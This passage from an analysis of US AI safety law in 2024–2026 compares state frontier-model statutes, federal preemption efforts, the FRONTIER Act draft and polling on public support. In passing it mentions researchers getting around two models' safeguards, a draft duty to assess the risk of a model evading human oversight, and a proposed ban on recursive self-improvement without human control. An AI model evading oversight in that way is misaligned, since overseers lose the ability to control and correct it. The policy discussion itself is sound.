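The Assembly had already begun its final recess (*Assembly Journal*, September 20, 2024). The legislature had 60 days to consider a veto, not counting days in joint recess, so the deadline was not much of an obstacle (California State Assembly, agenda for October 2, 2024). But members would have had to return before a new legislature took office in December, and Democrats, who held large majorities, would have had to defy a governor of their own party. California's legislature had not overridden a veto in more than four decades. The last action listed on FastDemocracy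 is "Consideration of Governor's veto pending" (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024).

The lack of an override is therefore poor evidence that legislators came to agree with Newsom.

### SB 53

Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The Senate gave the bill final approval by 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it exactly one year after the veto. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he described it as a blueprint for other states.

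The law requires any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model. If such a developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, it must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. For each new frontier model, it must then summarize its risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. Catastrophic risk here means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

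SB 53 lets large developers choose most of their own safety standards, then requires them to follow those standards. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million if a company breaks its own framework, makes certain false statements, or fails to publish a required document or report a serious incident. Unlike the fines in SB 1047, these penalties do not depend on harm or imminent danger, so SB 53 is easier to enforce when a company has only failed to publish or report something. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and a vague framework is harder to violate.

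Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. SB 53 requires neither. It also protects fewer whistleblowers than SB 1047 would have, because its new protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents.

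### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Legislature passed a stronger bill than SB 53. As passed, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required them to write a safety protocol, keep detailed test records and put appropriate safeguards in place. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the bill did not require an outside audit. It also had no section on whistleblowers.

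The New York bill partly addressed Newsom's concern about small models. It covered models made by distillation, which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Distillation is an obvious way to make a dangerous small model, but the bill would not have covered every one.

Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a bill closer to California's law. New York governors often sign a bill on condition that the legislature later pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) describes her opening proposal as almost a copy of SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, she reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless the legislature accepted California's text. Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor,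 then negotiated a compromise.

Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments on March 27, 2026. In a memorandum quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". That objection is reasonable for a phrase like "unreasonable risk", which a company might struggle to apply before a court had interpreted it, but it does not explain the 90% cut in the maximum fines.

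The amendments in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the original article, removing the ban on risky releases, the duty to put safeguards in place and the coverage of distilled models. Legislators won some provisions that California lacks. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, and describe "in detail" how they handle risk. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will oversee the law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

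### Which provisions survived

The table compares the vetoed bill with California's law and the two versions of New York's.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, plus large fine-tunes | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with over $500 million in revenue | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in computing, plus some distilled models; developers that had spent over $100 million on training | Same as SB 53 |
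| Duties by the time of release | Protocol, shutdown capability, risk assessment, safeguards | Published framework and risk summaries | Protocol, test records, safeguards | Published framework and risk summaries |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Required outside audit | Every year | No | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
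| Grounds for a fine | Violation that causes harm or imminent danger | Missing documents or reports, false statements, breach of own framework | Any violation of the safety and transparency duties | Same as SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

Disclosure requirements survived better than other popular measures. The two laws come fairly close to requiring companies to publish safety-test results, which about nine in ten people in the Verasight poll wanted. Neither law requires independent review before deployment, which was just as popular, or the off switch that most of the AI Policy Institute's sample wanted.

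Even SB 1047 fell short of what majorities told pollsters they wanted. It required annual audits, but it did not require an audit or an agency's approval before a model's release. The polls were national, so opinion in California or New York could differ somewhat.

### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Its definitions and disclosure rules closely follow California's, and its maximum fines match New York's. Unlike those two states, Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

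The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes rules meant to make the audit independent. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents and checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's framework and disclosure requirements, which include following the company's own framework. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, so the audit is weaker than the independent review that Verasight asked about.

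The politics were much easier than in California. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against the bill, and the House passed it unanimously, according to the Daily Herald's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. An audit requirement can evidently pass with votes from both parties, at least when it comes with small fines and no release ban.

Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have set a de facto national standard, because developers will operate their most advanced models in those states as well as everywhere else. This seems right for disclosure, since a framework that a company publishes for California is available to everyone. But the laws may not protect people elsewhere as well as a federal law would, because only officials in the three states can enforce them.

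### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado regulated AI according to its use, the approach Newsom seemed to prefer. Its 2024 act, SB 24-205, applied to "high-risk" systems that help make decisions about education, employment, financial services, health care and housing. It required developers to disclose information and reduce the risk of algorithmic discrimination, as LexisNexis explains in *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). It also imposed duties on businesses that used the systems. The act had no special rules for frontier models or catastrophes.

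Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act in May 2024 but expressed reservations about its effect on innovation, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The act was originally due to take effect in February 2026, according to Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*, but the state later moved the date to June 30.

On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that an AI model is a form of protected expression and that Colorado was forcing the company to promote the state's views. The US Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department based its argument instead on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging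 Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department alleged the act compelled developers to discriminate based on protected characteristics and also allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity.

A federal magistrate judge stopped Colorado from enforcing the act on April 27, after the state's own attorney general, Phil Weiser, joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines because legislators might soon replace the law. The order protected companies from penalties until two weeks after a ruling on a motion that xAI had yet to file, as Bloomberg Government reports in *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). It did not decide whether the act was constitutional.

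The legislature replaced Colorado's AI law with SB 26-189, which became law on May 14 and significantly scaled back the original, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Companies must tell consumers about AI's role in a decision but don't have to audit the system that made it, the local paper Yellow Scene reports. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* adds that many industries are exempt and that consumers cannot sue. The new law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

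The lawsuit added pressure, but it is hard to say how much it changed the result. Polis had doubted the act from the beginning, and Colorado had delayed it before xAI sued. Regulating AI by use did not protect the act from the objection that it burdened innovation, or from a challenge by the federal government.

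## Federal attempts to block state AI laws and the bills in Congress

By December 2026, Congress had neither stopped states from regulating AI nor passed any rules of its own for frontier models. Republican leaders tried and failed twice in 2025 to block state AI laws. President Trump then signed an executive order against those laws. In 2026, members of both parties wrote bills that would preempt some state laws and replace them with federal duties. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models off the market without any new law.

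### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

House Republicans added the ten-year moratorium to the large budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. The moratorium would have stopped states and cities from enforcing most laws aimed specifically at AI, without setting federal rules to replace them. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on May 22, 2025. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, so its passage is weak evidence that a majority of the House wanted to block state AI laws.

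Supporters chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, which avoids the filibuster. But every provision in such a bill must have a real effect on federal spending or revenue. A plain ban on state laws has no such effect, so Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on federal money for broadband. States that took the money would have to pause enforcement of their AI laws. His first version seemed to put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions meet the budget requirement, asked for changes, and Cruz then tied the condition to $500 million of new money. Democrats argued that the wording could still apply to the older funds.

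Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had other objections. Her state had passed a law in 2024 against imitating musicians' voices without permission, and she also wanted states to be free to protect children online. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year moratorium that exempted both kinds of law, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Companies could have used that condition to challenge the laws Blackburn wanted to save. She abandoned the deal the next day. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

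The moratorium's opponents had little in common beyond opposing it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors wanted to protect their states' powers. Child-safety groups feared losing laws on deepfakes and chatbots, and musicians feared losing Tennessee's law. Populist conservatives such as Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon saw the moratorium as a gift to large technology companies. Most Democrats objected to giving up consumer protections for nothing in return. Groups worried about catastrophic risk also joined the coalition, but they were not the reason it was so large.

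The 99–1 vote to remove the moratorium overstates the Senate's opposition to it. Senators were probably much closer to evenly divided. Two days earlier, Cruz had expected to pass a five-year version, but he lost his majority when Blackburn withdrew her support. He then voted for removal himself, because he had nothing to gain by making his colleagues defend an unpopular measure.

The vote is also poor evidence that senators wanted AI regulation, since a senator could oppose the moratorium out of respect for states' rights and still oppose every AI safety bill. Even so, the result agreed with the polls, in which more people opposed such a moratorium than supported it. Following public opinion was easier here than it would have been by passing a law, because Congress only had to leave things as they were.

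### The defense bill

Republican leaders tried again within five months. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that they were promoting language to block enforcement of state AI laws. This time House Majority Leader Steve Scalise looked to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defense bill every year, so leaders often attach measures that might not pass alone. Trump publicly called for a single federal standard in place of state rules.

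The defense bill was a harder route in one respect, because senators can filibuster it. Preemption would have required some Democratic support, and Democrats had no reason to give it without strong federal rules in exchange. On November 26, a group of House members wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers to oppose any return of a "sweeping moratorium" through the defense bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). They also objected to an executive order the White House was already preparing. In early December, Scalise conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for preemption.

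### What the December 2025 order can and cannot do

Trump signed the order on December 11. It gave several agencies the job of working against state AI laws:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force to sue states, for instance by arguing that their laws interfere with interstate commerce or conflict with existing federal rules.
- The Commerce Department would list the state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some leftover broadband money from states that had them.
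- The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.
- The Federal Trade Commission would explain how the federal ban on deceptive practices might override state laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers.

The order also asked Trump's advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would leave in place state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI. Concern about child safety had helped defeat the moratorium, so exempting child safety laws looks like an attempt to divide the coalition that had opposed it.

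None of this overturns a state law, because an agency can preempt state law only within the powers that Congress has given it. The privacy group EPIC bases its opposition on this point. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order. EPIC's legal position seems strong because Congress has never passed a statute on how AI companies must manage catastrophic risk, so an agency would have to find authority to preempt state laws in older statutes about telecommunications or consumer fraud.

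The argument about interstate commerce is also weak. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though most of the farmers who had to change their practices were in other states. A state law that covers companies both inside and outside the state is hard to strike down just because it is costly elsewhere. SB 53 covers both, and many of the companies it regulates are in California.

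The Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado's law would be much harder to make against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which do not address how AI treats different groups of people. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the argument.

The order may have had more effect through pressure than through the courts. The White House also lobbied against a Republican-controlled state's bill, Utah's transparency bill for frontier developers. A threat to broadband money probably matters more to a rural state than to California. But the order did not deter the states that mattered most for frontier AI. New York and Illinois both enacted their frontier laws after it.

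### Voluntary review and a forced withdrawal

The administration's position changed in the spring of 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, traces the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented ability to find and exploit software weaknesses. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed concerns about AI's national security risks and concentrated on preempting state safety laws.

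On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for companies to work with federal agencies on national security assessments of frontier models. The government may get access to a model up to 30 days before its release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*).

Ten days later the Commerce Department went beyond a voluntary framework and sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells a single company that it needs an export license for a product that the general rules may not cover. The letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and came after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills describes this as the first direct use of US export controls on the weights of an AI model. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial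 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. By its reasoning, any company that has seen a competitor lose its two best models for almost three weeks will want the government's approval before releasing a model, whether or not a rule requires it.

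In other respects the arrangement is unlike licensing. A licensing law would normally set out what a company must show, how long officials have to decide and where the company can appeal. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework in early November. A developer therefore can't tell in advance what would make a model unacceptable, and the public can't tell whether the reviews are any good.

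In August, five Democratic senators asked the Trump administration to explain its standards for judging a model's national security risk, according to the Office of Senator Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reports that they thought the administration had alternated between doing too little and overstepping. They warned that unpredictable intervention could push customers toward Chinese models, which might create new security risks.

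This episode complicates the claim that the United States has no AI safety policy. For about three weeks, the government exercised a stronger power than anything in SB 1047, which would have let developers decide whether to release their models. Most respondents to a Verasight survey wanted the government to be able to block a dangerous system, and in June 2026 it did something close to that. But nothing requires this administration or the next one to test a model, publish the results or act on them.

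### The Great American AI Act

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Four other members, two from each party, joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a safety framework, as SB 53 already requires. The framework would also have to cover risks from models a company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

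In exchange, the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal version. It would also override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. The draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

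The sponsors argued that safety standards for a few national companies belong in federal law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, which gave more members a reason to support it but also more of them something to dislike.

Safety groups objected mainly to the preemption. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules. He called the preemption a "generational mistake" because it would turn the present minimum for state laws into a maximum. His group ran advertisements against it in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but thought its protections were too weak to justify taking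 power from the states.

Bullock, who works at the Institute for Law & AI, reached a similar conclusion more reluctantly. He called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress changed it. The draft's ban on regulating "development" could block much more than the frontier rules it was meant to replace. A state law on training data or privacy might count as regulating development even if it had nothing to do with catastrophes, and the draft would have put no federal rule in its place.

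The draft also had opponents who wanted less regulation or more state power. Axios' *AI+ Government* noted when the draft came out that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Many AI companies favored preemption because they wanted one set of rules, but activists on the left and right wanted the states to go further. Sponsors might lose the White House's support if they strengthened the federal requirements, but they would lose the Democrats by weakening them.

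### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan responded in late July with a narrower bill that dropped most of the provisions unrelated to frontier safety. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors.

The bill divides companies into three groups, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). Each larger group must also follow the rules for the smaller ones:

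| Developer | Size | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pass an independent compliance audit every year |
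| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organization to assess whether its safety measures are adequate |

For the largest companies, the FRONTIER Act would go well beyond state law. Illinois's audits will cover only compliance, while the act would also require assessors to judge whether a company's framework is good enough. The assessors would report at least every six months and could see unredacted records. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

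The standard in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is more debatable. A company would have reduced catastrophic risk enough when a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Comparing the two is reasonable in principle, since no useful model will be completely safe. But companies tend to be confident about the benefits of their products, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance that a model will help cause a disaster. An assessor who expected a model to greatly speed up medical research could accept quite a large risk. SB 1047's "unreasonable risk" standard was vaguer, but it did not so openly allow large benefits to justify large risks.

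The bill would also protect licensed assessors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed. Without some protection, few firms might agree to assess a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But an assessor with little to lose may be less careful, and the company it assesses pays its fee. To prevent this, the bill relies on licensing, conflict-of-interest rules and the threat of losing the license.

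#### Emergency orders

The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, even one that a company used only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. If the company asked for a hearing within ten days, the department would have to decide the case within 30 days of the request. It could then issue a 90-day final order and renew it by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

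Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. A model could therefore be unavailable for more than six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. That is a long time for a company, but the alternative would be to let a model that might enable a mass attack stay in use during the litigation.

The bill would also limit the executive by making the emergency power the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been the law in June 2026, the Commerce Department would have had to make written findings and give Anthropic a hearing, provided that its real reason was such a risk. It might have avoided these requirements by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals. Even so, companies that disliked the June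 episode have some reason to prefer the bill to the present arrangement.

#### Narrower preemption

The FRONTIER Act would preempt state rules for AI developers in three areas:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks
- outside audits and assessments of those risks
- reports of safety incidents

It would leave states free to protect minors, regulate the use of AI and apply general laws to AI companies. The sponsors' summary says the clause is aimed at laws like SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. The preemption covers less than the June draft's, which would have ended after three years, but it could last longer because the summary gives no expiry date.

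The federal duties would generally be stricter than the ones they displaced. Under the federal bill, each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that failed to publish its framework for 30 days might owe up to $30 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. People in the other 47 states would gain rules that their own legislatures have not passed, but states could not strengthen those rules if Congress made them too weak or never updated them.

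The second concern is serious because the Commerce Department could raise the bill's computing threshold but not lower it. If models below the threshold became dangerous, as Newsom warned they could when he vetoed SB 1047, Congress would have to pass another law, and states could no longer require disclosure or audits for those models.

Some critics of the June draft thought the new bill was a real improvement. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent audits of AI, called it the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing the narrower preemption and the audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* still objected to the preemption and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, described it as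 still mainly a bill to make AI development more visible, though with much stronger enforcement.

Even the FRONTIER Act leaves out one popular measure, a review that a company must pass before it releases a model. The bill's assessments are regular and continuing, but a company can release a model without a favorable one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found the same tendency in the states, where the strongest proposals had failed and the bills that became law mostly followed what companies were already doing. The FRONTIER Act is more demanding than those state laws, but it had not passed by December 2026.

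### Other bills

In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program before deployment. A year later the two were still pressing for a floor vote. The Sanders–Casar bill for a pause would go furthest. The American AI Security Act, introduced on September 18, 2026, contains mandatory requirements, unlike the June order.

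Congress has been more active on narrow harms. In May 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fake ones made with AI. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) shows that in January 2026 the Senate also passed a bill to let victims of sexually explicit deepfakes sue the people responsible. A bill against deceptive AI content about federal candidates had been introduced but had not advanced by June. Congress can evidently pass an AI law when the harm is familiar and the victims are easy to identify.

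### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027, when sponsors will have to reintroduce all the bills above. Democratic control should help bills that impose strong federal duties, though they will still need some Republican votes and Trump's signature.

The Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) reported on November 20 that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails quickly. The day before, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado had written to Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. He asked for rules on day one, including support for outside evaluation and measures against cyberattacks and biological weapons. His office also said the Senate should consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable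 AI without human control. Such a ban would come closer to slowing AI development than anything in the FRONTIER Act.

Hickenlooper also suggested a Senate select committee on AI. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona had already asked for a bipartisan one after a former Anthropic researcher publicly warned about the industry's race to build AI that can improve itself, according to the Office of Senator Gallego's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Van Hollen proposed a joint committee with the House instead. He also promised to move bipartisan bills that would require independent evaluation of leading AI companies and make developers liable for the risks they create, according to Giella's *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (2026).

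A new committee could give senators more expertise and stop several existing committees from competing over the same bill, but senators could also create it instead of passing a bill. In 2023 Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a series of forums on AI with company leaders and other experts. They led to a policy roadmap in 2024 but no law on frontier safety. Hickok and Rotenberg think his main mistake was holding so much of this work in private. Openness might have increased the pressure on senators, but the forums also lacked a specific set of bills and a leader committed to bringing them to a vote, both of which Van Hollen is now promising.

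### Popular measures and the law in December 2026

The table below lists five measures that pollsters have asked about and compares each with laws that are in force or already signed. Some entries involve judgment. California gets "partly enacted" for disclosure because a developer must publish a summary of the results of its catastrophic risk assessments rather than the full test results, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. The federal government gets "partly enacted" for the power to block a release because it used export controls to force a withdrawal, although Congress did not write those controls with AI safety in mind. State authority is "partly enacted" at the federal level because no statute takes it away, but the December 2025 order directs agencies to challenge state laws.

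| Measure | Federal | California | New York |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publishing safety-test results | Absent | Partly enacted | Partly enacted, from January 2027 |
| Independent review before release | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Government power to block a dangerous release | Partly enacted, through export controls | Absent | Absent |
| State authority to regulate AI | Partly enacted | Enacted, through SB 53 | Enacted, through the RAISE Act |
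| Slower AI development | Absent | Absent | Absent |

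## The view that the majorities are shallow

Polls may exaggerate how much the public wants AI regulation, and therefore the gap between opinion and policy. Many people answer questions about policies they have never considered, and their answers depend on how the pollster describes the policies. One poll on SB 1047 found support ahead by 39 points, while another a month later found it behind by 18, mostly because the wording differed. But majorities have kept choosing mandatory safety rules over none after hearing the case against them. Shallow opinion therefore explains the fate of particular bills better than it explains the lack of any federal safety law.

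### Why people answer questions they have not thought about

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse examined interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some questions, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, so many people switched sides between interviews that Converse concluded most of them were in effect guessing. He later called such answers non-attitudes. People guess partly because they feel expected to answer. Around 1980, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in Cincinnati about repealing a fictitious Public Affairs Act of 1975, and about a third gave an opinion.

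John Zaller gave a less bleak account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). He argued that most people hold a mix of considerations for and against a policy, and answer survey questions from whichever come to mind. Someone asked about AI testing might think of a chatbot that gave a teenager terrible advice, or of a slow state licensing office. The answer is sincere, but another question or another week's news could have produced a different one. People seem to hold such a mix of considerations about AI. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that a majority of adults expect AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and that a majority also expect valuable ones.

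People also tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them. In an experiment by Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, most people in one group agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, while most people in a second group agreed that social conditions are more to blame. This bias inflates agreement on questions that offer only one side.

Pollsters seldom mention the drawbacks of regulation. Gallup did mention slower AI development, but that isn't a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast, as most people did in the AP-NORC poll. A question that mentioned higher prices, lost jobs or a delayed medicine would be a harder test of support.

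Support for "regulation" is weak evidence of support for a particular bill. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed polls from several countries and found that simple differences in terminology can produce vastly different answers. It also found that people who want AI regulation trust neither companies nor governments to handle it well alone. In 2023, 63% of Americans said that regulators did not understand new technologies well enough to regulate them. Someone with these views could easily support more regulation but oppose a new agency.

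### The rival polls on SB 1047

Both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 had polls to cite. In July 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found that a large majority supported the bill. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, publicized a poll with the opposite result. Adam Rosenblatt of the polling firm Bold Decision conducted that poll, and his *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024) gives its full wording.

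In September, after criticism of its earlier questions, the AI Policy Institute wrote new ones with Dean Ball, a Mercatus Center researcher who was skeptical of regulating AI. The results are in *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*.

| | AI Policy Institute, July | Rosenblatt, August | AI Policy Institute with Ball, September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respondents | 1,000 Californians | 1,005 likely voters | 1,018 likely voters |
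| Description of the bill | Makes developers of advanced AI run safety tests, and makes them liable for catastrophic harm if they did not take "appropriate precautions" | Creates a state agency to decide how companies can develop AI models, and could make small startups pay tens of millions in fines for not following "orders from state bureaucrats" | Makes developers of large models adopt safety protocols, conduct audits and certify compliance; creates a state board and lets the attorney general sue |
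| Argument for | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons | None | Future AI could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Argument against | Red tape would harm innovation, push companies out of California and hit small and open-source developers hardest | Companies might leave, taking investment and jobs with them | Harm to open-source AI could concentrate power in the industry |
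| Support | 59% | 28% | 62% |
| Oppose | 20% | 46% | 25% |

Californians can hardly have changed their minds that much between July and August. Bold Decision's pollsters also primed respondents just before asking about the bill, by telling them that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years, and then asking how important it was for the state to lead the industry.

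The question also described the bill misleadingly. The American Prospect pointed out that the bill's $100 million threshold was higher than the estimated training cost of any model known at the time, so a company that could owe tens of millions in fines was not a small startup. The Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language. That is partly fair, since the bill did contain large fines and, at that stage, a new state division. But the division would not have decided how companies could develop their models.

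The Chamber's poll is therefore a bad guide to what Californians thought of the actual bill. It is a better guide to how much a hostile advertising campaign could reduce support, because advertisements would have used similar language and many voters would never have heard a reply. A legislator could reasonably worry about such a campaign. Even so, opponents did not make up a majority of respondents, who were given a description with no reason to support the bill.

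The institute's July question was more balanced but also had problems. Few people would object to liability for a company that failed to take appropriate precautions. The question also left out the new state division, one of the bill's less popular parts. When the poll asked about the division separately, 53% supported it and 34% were unsure, while 74% supported requiring safety measures.

Other answers in the July poll suggest that much of the support was soft. Although 59% supported the bill, only 47% said their representatives should vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Opposition was also lower on the voting question, at 15% compared with 20%, so people were less certain about the vote but not more opposed. The poll later asked whether SB 1047 was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough. It reported no "not sure" answers, and 60% said "just right". Many of those people had presumably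 been unsure how their representatives should vote, which is close to what Converse meant by a non-attitude.

The September poll is the most useful of the three because a critic of the bill helped to write it. At first, 62% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. After a longer set of arguments, 54% agreed more with the bill's supporters and 28% with its opponents. Once the pollsters named prominent people and groups on each side, the split was 48% to 33%. Democrats moved the most, from 68% supporting the bill at first to 50% siding with its supporters after learning that the critics included Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed. Republicans went from 53% to 47%. Zaller's theory predicts something like this, since people with weak opinions tend to take cues from politicians they trust. But the later questions asked which side people agreed with, not whether they supported the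 bill, so some of the fall may be due to the change of question.

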